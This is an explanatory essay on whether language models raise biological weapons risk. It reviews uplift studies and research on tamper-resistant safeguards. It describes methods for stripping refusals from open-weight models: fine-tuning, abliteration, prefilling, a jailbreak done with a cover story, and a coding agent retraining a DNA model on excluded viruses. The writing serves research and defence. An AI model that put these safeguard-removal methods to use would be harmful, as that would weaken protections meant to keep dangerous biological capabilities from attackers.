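Even a thorough test of a modified model mostly measures how well it answers written questions. On SecureBio's virology test, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models in the Hindustan Times article scored between 55% and 61%. The test covers troubleshooting on paper, where somebody has already noticed the problem and described it accurately, so the scores don't show that the models are more than twice as good at virology. In a laboratory, a novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in the Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

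Laboratory work is also visual. Because gpt-oss handles only text, it can't look at a photograph of a failed experiment, and OpenAI names this as a limit on its usefulness in the laboratory. The limit doesn't affect the model on a written test, where everything is already in words.

Other omissions make the scores look too reassuring. Many tests allow one question and one answer, while a real user can ask for clarification, report what happened and try again. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls the compliance figures from one such benchmark a lower bound for this reason. Question-and-answer tests also miss models' ability to use software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which might lower the expertise that its users need.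 The paper recommends testing whether agents can go on to do design work with it.

The grading also introduces errors. OpenAI had AI models mark the long answers about biological threats and the ProtocolQA answers. It checked the marking of the long answers against the judgement of one trusted biosecurity expert. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, concluded that their own automated grader needed more rigorous study to establish its accuracy. They found it particularly hard to write marking schemes that deal properly with the order of steps. A protocol that includes every step but has two in the wrong order may fail completely, and a grader that checks for the presence of each step could still give it a high mark.

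Scores on separate skills are also hard to combine. Suppose a project has five stages and a model's help gives someone a 70% chance of getting through each. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 17%. But if one stage depends on a skill the model can't supply, the chance may be close to zero however good the other scores are. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) call for benchmarks built around the structure of the whole task, which would show such gaps. They think existing models already increase the risk.

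Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack, which would also require materials, laboratory work and a way to use the result. Nobody can safely test the whole path, so researchers test parts of it, which she calls snapshots. Most of these tests leave out the person using the model. The first randomised laboratory trial to include novices found that AI gave them no significant help.

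## Whether an unrestricted model helps people cause harm

Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who don't, and usually report a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

A ratio of 2 means people with the model succeeded twice as often as people without it, and a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The study that linked removing refusals to pandemic risk had no group without a model, so nobody can calculate this ratio from its results.

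### A hackathon with two versions of Llama 2

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT for 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played a bioterrorist trying to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that would probably not spread far today, because most people have some immunity to it.

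Participants put their requests to two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 side by side, and could also search the web. The team called one version "Base", though it was Meta's ordinary chat model with its safety training intact. The other, "Spicy", came from independent developers who had removed the refusals by fine-tuning, for about $200. The team spent another $20 training it on published virology papers, which they say did not noticeably improve it.

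Gopal and colleagues told participants to state their bad intentions openly. They were mainly interested in future models with reliable safeguards, and they reasoned that a current model given an openly harmful request would behave much like a future model that catches every harmful one. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction strictly. The chat model almost always refused them, and after one refusal it often turned down follow-up questions that were not openly malicious. The modified version nearly always tried to help, though it often mentioned ethics or the law first.

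To score the results, the team privately worked out several feasible routes to obtaining the virus from public sources and listed the key information each required. They then looked for that information in the participants' chat logs. After one to three hours, no participant had all the key information for any route, though one came very close. All but one participant said the modified version was much more helpful than the original.

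When participants had missed an item, the team asked the modified model about it, and each time it supplied the information. They estimate that the model could guide someone through the easiest route in 30 minutes, if that person could recognise and ignore its mistakes. In *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, a forum thread about the paper, one critic replied that such a person would already have to know the answer. That goes a little too far, since spotting a wrong answer is often easier than producing the right one. But the participants did lose a lot of time to the model's invented facts and citations.

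### The forecast about future models

The hackathon showed that a modified model would answer openly malicious questions that the original refused, and that some people could use it to gather much of the relevant information in an afternoon. Gopal and colleagues concluded more broadly that releasing the weights of more capable models, however well safeguarded, will spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents. They did not think that openly releasing the models of 2023 clearly did more harm than good, but predicted that releasing later ones would.

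This forecast assumes that later models will have more knowledge and make fewer mistakes, and that their safeguards will be just as easy to remove. Both assumptions have been fairly accurate so far. By 2025, open models were outscoring strong individual experts on one written test of practical biology, and fine-tuning still removes refusals. The forecast also assumes that better advice leads more people to succeed, and the hackathon provides no evidence about that.

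The original chat model contained the same information as the modified one, and a patient user could get it by jailbreaking the model. One participant did this with a cover story that the modified model had suggested. A real attacker would have no reason to reveal their intentions, so the two versions would probably differ less in practice than they did at the hackathon.

### No internet-only group

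In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) proposed that evidence about biological misuse should show both that the model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking it is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. Textbooks explain the physics of atomic bombs, for example, but a would-be bomb maker still can't get refined uranium.

The hackathon did not test either condition. The team built its checklist from public sources, so an expert could evidently find everything on it without a model. How much a non-expert could find with a search engine in the same three hours is unknown. 1a3orn found the same gap in an earlier exercise, in which students without advanced scientific training questioned several chatbots about causing a pandemic.

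The essay also criticises a revision to the hackathon paper. Critics had pointed out that some of the modified model's answers might have come from the virology papers the team had added to its training data. In a second version of the paper, the team stated that this extra training had made no real difference. That may well be true, but the team did not report a test of it.

Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that all the information was already on the internet. They replied that a model can be dangerous without containing secret information, because it saves people from searching through many pages and explains difficult material to beginners. In their words, "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." 1a3orn rewrote this passage with "Google search" in place of language models and remarked that few readers would want to outlaw search engines for that reason. The parody shows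 that convenience alone is a weak reason to restrict a technology, but only a comparison could settle whether the convenience of a language model is small.

In the discussion under 1a3orn's essay, one of the paper's authors accepted much of the criticism. They agreed that including a group using a search engine would have made the study considerably more rigorous, and that the results do not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. But they stood by the claim about future models, arguing that people use models as cheap expert tutors and not just to look up facts.

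A SecureBio employee in the same discussion also wanted to see a control group, but added that people who work on biological risks often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants new laws based on secret information must be especially careful with the evidence they do publish. By the end, critics and defenders largely agreed that nobody had yet shown uplift from current models, though they still disagreed about how much to do before someone did.

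### Attack plans with and without a model

A controlled experiment followed within months, described in the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve three-person teams each planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the written plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility.

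The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This gives a low score to a plan that is good in one respect and very poor in the other. One team that used a model scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the ability of language models as of summer 2023.

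That is a strong conclusion to draw from 12 teams. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The people on a team also seem to have mattered more than the model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, although both had a model. Another extra team, whose members were good at jailbreaking, came first with 5.24, but judging by its chat logs, it seems to have done well mainly by reading academic papers. It also skipped the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither this experiment nor another early one should count as conclusive.

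One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. A commenter on *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* pointed out that the results therefore apply more to models behind an API than to open ones, whose safeguards a user can remove. This is a fair criticism, but in 2023 a model that refused less was not obviously more useful. The other model was more willing to discuss an attack, and its teams did worse, averaging 2.96 compared with 3.64 for the teams whose model often refused. Some of the teams with the more willing model said they had spent a lot of time checking its answers.

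### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners with the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked.

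The five tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a standard laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff set the goals but did not teach the techniques or explain which materials to use. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The team registered its main measure, completion of the three core tasks, before the trial began. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a risk ratio of 0.79. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Registering the measure in advance and not telling the assessors which group each participant was in left less room for the industry's interest to affect the result.

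### Why the trial does not rule out uplift

So few people completed the core tasks that one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and three more would have put that group ahead by over a third. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

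Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step.

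Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. The upper limit is the same as for the main measure by coincidence. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the team designed the analysis after it was clear that few people had finished.

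A small advantage on each task did not add up to a large one overall. The same statistical model put the effect on completing all three core tasks at only 1.32, whereas an effect of 1.42 multiplied over three tasks would be about 2.9.

### Better results on a computer

Novices benefited far more in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants with models also outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

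The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the interval for laboratory tasks. The figures are not directly comparable, because one measures accurate answers and the other measures completed experiments. But a fourfold gain on written problems did not carry over to laboratory work in 2025.

Part of the reason may be that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The models also often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with models ordered supplies sooner, they chose the right ones no more often. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the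 models. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, they found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier.

Whether novices failed because of bad advice or poor manual skill matters for forecasts, because a more accurate model would fix only the advice. If most failures came from wrong answers, later models could help novices considerably more than the models in the trial did.

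The participants may also have used the models poorly. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to the model. But the participants who used models most did no better at cell culture than the others, so using models more does not seem to be enough on its own.

### Applying the results to modified open models

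None of these studies gave people an open model without refusals, compared them with an internet-only group and had them do laboratory work.

| Study | Safeguards on the models | Internet-only group | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Refusals removed from one of two versions | No | No |
| Mouton and colleagues | In place | Yes | No |
| Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues | In place, but little obstacle for most participants | Yes | No |
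| Hong and colleagues | Safety classifiers off | Yes | Yes |

The laboratory trial still suggests that a modified open model from the summer of 2025 would probably have helped novices no more than the trial's closed models did. Those models included o3, which did better on most biology tests than the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be dangerous. The tasks were ordinary laboratory work, which safety training rarely blocks, so refusals probably did not hold participants back much.

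This reasoning does not extend to the open models of late 2026, which are more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them will improve.

### From information to an attack

Besides information, an attacker would need to obtain the materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra of RAND sees technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout this process. The laboratory trial covered only part of it. Participants were given a working laboratory and supplies, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. The 5–7% completion rate for the core tasks therefore doesn't show how many novices could produce a virus on their own.

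Sceptics think these other barriers matter more than information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the studies available at the time did not support popular fears, and called for research on the whole chain from development to deployment. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, thought an AI tool fine-tuned for biology might be riskier than a general chatbot, but that the physical engineering would remain very difficult. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay who has a molecular biology degree suggested that a committed terrorist should probably just take an undergraduate microbiology course.

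Biological attacks are also very rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. That is about 0.017%, although their report gives the figure as 0.0001%. The median number of deaths in the 36 attacks was zero.

People who worry more about AI interpret the same history differently. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME, in *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that a lack of expertise was one of the main reasons past attempts to make biological weapons failed. If he is right, attacks have been rare partly because would-be attackers lacked expertise that AI could help provide. Brent and McKelvey go further, saying models can already guide motivated users to develop such weapons. They base this on examples of the guidance models provide, which is weaker evidence than a trial of what people can do with that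 guidance.

In the laboratory trial, even specialists misjudged which steps would stop a beginner. They expected cell culture to be hard, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The cloning and virus production tasks proved harder than expected. These errors give both sides some reason for caution, because claims about whether information or hands-on skill is the main barrier rely on the same kind of judgement.

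The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give to a very small chance of a catastrophe. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. It assumes that the models would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or a deadlier pandemic. According to the essay, the estimate is quite uncertain and depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

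No trial of 153 people could detect a change that small in the risk of a pandemic. This is one reason people who accept such estimates find null results only slightly reassuring. Sceptics can reply, just as fairly, that an estimate nobody can test is a poor basis for restricting a useful technology.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the real risk depends on which people these tools help most, and notes that the typical mass shooter in the United States has no particular expertise or resources. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer he expects AI agents to start running specialised biology tools for users and explaining the results in plain language.

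At the other extreme, Guerra says that safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but won't slow a sophisticated state with its own weapons programme. She therefore recommends several layers of defence, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection and tracing attacks to their source. These measures would work whether or not the attacker's model refuses requests. A trained biologist who lacks one particular skill falls between the novice and the state. Hong and colleagues excluded people with that much laboratory experience, so their trial doesn't estimate how much a model would help such a biologist.

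## Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

The removal experiments led researchers to seek safeguards in the weights that still work after someone else has trained the model further. They call this tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance is a matter of degree, and practical methods can at best make removal burdensome.

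### Self-destructing models

Slightly before the 2023 attacks on Llama 2, Peter Henderson and four others proposed "self-destructing models", which would remain useful for legitimate tasks but learn harmful ones badly. They worked with BERT-style models, an older type that reads text in both directions and fills in gaps instead of writing replies. Their method simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and tried to maximize the fine-tuned model's error on the harmful task.

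Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found a weakness in that objective. The attacker's error rose sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning and then fell back, so a real attacker would only have to continue fine-tuning.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assumed an attacker who has the weights, uses only fine-tuning and spends far less than pretraining would cost. Anyone with a pretraining budget could build a model without safeguards instead.

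The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values. TAR then repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how much harmful knowledge or behaviour the attacked copy has regained.
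3. Work out which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful, and apply it to the original model.
4. In the same update, adjust the original to keep its ordinary abilities.

The last three steps form the outer loop, which the team ran 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

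Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. L_TR is high when the attacked copy is harmful. L_retain is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary ability, which the team measured by the model's error on harmless text and by how far its activations had drifted. The two λs set the balance between these losses.

For the third step, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. An exact calculation would have to trace each original weight's effect through all 64 steps of the attack. For example, if the attack moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, and the attacked copy would be less harmful with a lower value, TAR lowers the original 0.30.

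For hazardous knowledge, the team also replaced the objective that had failed. Instead of making the attacker's error as large as possible, they maximised the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely, so the attacked copy is left guessing. It also has a ceiling, which for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is ln 128,000, or about 11.8. The attacker's error has no ceiling, and training that maximises it can spiral out of control. With entropy, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. For refusals, TAR uses the DPO objective, which favours weights that still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

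### TAR's own results

The team tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. A model that guesses at random would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

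| Subject | No safeguard | Best alternative, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

By these figures, TAR was far more durable than anything else the team tried, but it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Few developers would accept that loss in a model they want people to use.

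TAR's strong results were for unlearning, and it did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the model answered 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3, and its conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Even by its makers' account, TAR had not solved the problem found in the 2023 experiments.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, independently tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. Henderson was one of the testers, so the group was not hostile to the goal. RepNoise is meant to turn a model's activations on harmful requests into noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

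Researchers retested TAR and RepNoise using only the kinds of attack each was said to resist, and at first changed almost nothing about the original tests. They ran each attack five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The TAR team had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely against its biosecurity safeguard and that the third brought the WMDP score back to about 45%. In the most successful of the five runs, all three attacks brought it above 60%. With RepNoise, the most successful runs at two of three training speeds left the model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2.

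The original figures fell within the range of the five runs, so this doesn't suggest that either team misreported anything. Each team had reported a single run, but results vary widely between runs, and an attacker can keep repeating the attack.

Attacks also became more reliable when the testers used standard training software or slightly different settings. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP when evaluators compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but over 45% when they put the question in chat format and read the whole answer. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama 3 would have refused.

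Part of TAR's resistance came from instability during the attacker's fine-tuning. In the attacks that tended to fail, the error jumped in the first few steps, and the large weight changes that followed probably damaged the model. When the testers kept the early steps stable, the attack worked consistently. This looks much like the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in the older objective and meant to remove.

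Fine-tuning TAR on text that the safeguard was supposed to leave alone also restored most of the WMDP biology score. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. Harmless text can't teach a model hazardous facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

### Stating a threat model

Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging results across attacks. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps, but 20 of the 28 used the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which the TAR team had found to defeat the safeguard. If 26 attacks left a model scoring 25% and the other two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%. The safeguard would appear almost completely successful, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works. The revised TAR paper claims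 resistance to hundreds of steps and acknowledges that its robustness to LoRA varies.

The critique suggests that ratings for burglar-resistant safes show a better way to state such claims. One common rating certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of tools. A developer could similarly state which modifications a safeguard withstands, and for how long. The comparison understates the threat to AI safeguards a little, because a burglar has limited time alone with a safe, while someone with a model's weights can make any number of copies and work on them in private for years.

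Qi and colleagues want defenders to repeat attacks, tailor them to the defence being tested and report the worst result. They also say a narrower claim can be worth making. A safeguard that survives only ordinary fine-tuning by well-meaning customers would still prevent many accidents.

### TamperBench

Defences were hard to compare because teams had tested them with different attacks and scoring methods. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models against the same nine attacks. The models included chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, their base versions, and five variants of Llama 3 with added defences. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

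Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, based on whether a response complies and how specific and convincing it is. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without this limit, the version of one Qwen3 model that scored as most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. A model that has lost so much ability may answer any request, but its answers are unlikely to be much help.

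All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, although Mistral's chat model started closer to that range, at 0.64 before any attack. The most effective method averaged 0.84 across the models, only slightly more than ordinary full fine-tuning at 0.82 and LoRA at 0.81, so attackers gain little from using more sophisticated methods. In a few preliminary tests, larger models were no safer, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93.

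The University of Waterloo's announcement that researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 models slightly overstates the result, because the base models among them had no safety training to defeat. The result for the chat models is clear, and it updates the 2023 findings with newer models and a stricter test.

Added defences helped very little. The public version of TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it got only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary Llama 3. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

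Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. Four changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general abilities and still left them scoring at least 0.70 for harm. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences did better against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and to data in which one example in 50 was harmful. After the team tuned the defences for this attack, a method called Booster gave the best result, cutting the score on Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07. On a base Llama 3, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, the same protected models all scored at least 0.82. The weak attack resembles a company with some bad examples in its training data more than someone trying to misuse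 a model, so these defences may be useful against accidental loss of safety training, though not against the deliberate misuse that motivated them.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Most of this work assumes the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defences against two attacks that require no training. Abliteration edits the refusal direction out of the weights, and prefilling supplies the start of the response.

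One of the defences was TAR. The other, SEAM, is a newer version of the self-destructing model. During training it compares two gradients, g_harm for harmful answers and g_benign for ordinary ones, and pushes them to point in opposite directions. Suppose an attacker then takes a small training step of size η to make harmful answers more likely. The model's error on ordinary text changes by about

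−η × (g_harm · g_benign)

When the gradients oppose each other, the product in brackets is negative and the whole expression is positive, so the error on ordinary text goes up. The more the attacker trains, the worse the model gets at everything else. But abliteration doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so this defense doesn't work against it.

The table gives attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, before and after abliteration.

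| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports its HarmBench figure as 33% in one place and 77% in another for what it describes as the same search. The higher figure seems more plausible, since five randomly chosen variants of the edit already reached 52%. Prefilling was much less effective, raising SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6%, though the team used only one generic opening and expected better ones to work better.

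These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, so they overstate how often a single modified model would answer. But an attacker doesn't need all 96, because ten variants chosen in advance using separate test requests recovered 85% of the full success rate on average.

Kuo and colleagues propose Abliteration-Resistant Tuning, which extends TAR's approach by simulating abliteration during training. Developers can add it to existing defences. It cuts the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. If abliteration beats a defence 96% of the time, a 20% cut would still leave it succeeding over 75% of the time.

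Developers could be adding newly discovered attacks to the training for a long time. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also calls resistance to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers usually report tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. A step is one update of the weights after a batch of examples, so its size varies:

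tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example

A hundred fine-tuning steps use 800 examples at 8 per step, or 6,400 at 64 per step. Larger models also need more computation for the same step, roughly ten times as much at 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion.

Mixing training steps with training examples causes confusion. Casper and colleagues write that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look very large. But 300 steps of 32 examples each would be 9,600 examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in units, although the re-tests of TAR and RepNoise show that some of it is real.

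Money is a more useful measure for policy. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay about biological risk, discusses the most durable method so far, leaving hazardous text out of the training data. That method withstood up to 10,000 steps on models with about 7 billion parameters, which the essay estimates would cost roughly $200. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent about as much to remove the refusals from Llama 2. The two estimates differ by several times, but a person with a credit card could afford either amount.

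Larger models might cost more to attack. The essay assumes that the cost C of defeating a safeguard grows with the number of parameters N as

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

If the cost of an attack is proportional to model size raised to the power k, and attacking a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200, then attacking a model 100 times larger would cost $20,000 at k = 1 and $2,000 at k = 0.5. The essay reports finding no published measurement of k for any safeguard. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make k smaller.

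Computing gets cheaper every year. Hardware trends suggest that the price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break today for the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. Including better training methods raises the factor to 4.2 and the required cost today to over $700,000. This second estimate is much less certain, because methods that make new models cheaper to train don't necessarily make an old safeguard cheaper to remove. But they do let an attacker train an equally capable model without a safeguard, and the cost of doing that sets an upper limit on how much any safeguard is worth.

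### Unlimited attempts

A guarantee against a fixed number of steps also says little about someone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Kuo and colleagues tested random variants of their edit against SEAM. A single variant worked on 4% of AdvBench requests, at least one of 20 variants worked on 49%, and at least one of all 96 worked on 96%. If each variant had an independent 4% chance of working, the last two figures would be 56% and 98%.

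The developer cannot repair downloaded copies of a model or see attempts to remove its safeguards, so the safeguards have to withstand methods invented after the model's release.

### Coding agents and the skill barrier

The dollar cost of an attack doesn't reflect the skill it requires. Removing ordinary refusals now takes almost no skill, since anyone can download a model that has already been modified or use software that modifies one. But defeating a defence such as TAR still takes someone who can work out why an attack is failing and adjust it.

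In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that AI agents able to write and run code will soon do this work. They tried it in March 2026 with Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences in the way a language model predicts text. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, had a coding agent fine-tune the model on such viruses. This took a weekend and about $760, and the agent did not refuse any requests.

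The experiment is more of a demonstration than a measurement. The retrained model clearly improved at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks for similar work, but had lacked useful code that other researchers published later. Because Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, the test is better evidence that an agent can substitute for knowledge of biology than for knowledge of machine learning, which is what an attacker must lack for a tamper-resistant model to stay protected. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider the modified model low-risk because other public models already do better.

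Agents have improved quickly since then, and their developers train them specifically for this kind of engineering. It is probably unwise to rely on fine-tuning remaining difficult when people will be able to download the model for years.

### Whom a higher cost would deter

Defenders of this research can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Qi and colleagues grant that even the defences they broke may make attacks harder in some cases. Righetti and colleagues describe data filtering as a way to slow or deter people instead of blocking them, and the essay on moving targets treats safeguards mainly as a way to gain time for other protections. Such safeguards may be enough to make a teenager with an evening to spare give up, even if a funded group would carry on.

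It is reasonable to argue that a higher cost would deter misuse, but a person who can pay to make and release a biological agent is unlikely to abandon the plan over $10,000 of computing, as the essay points out. One group can also pay that sum and share the modified model with everyone else. A higher cost would deter more people if those able to pay it had reasons not to publish their modified models, or if hosting sites removed them quickly.

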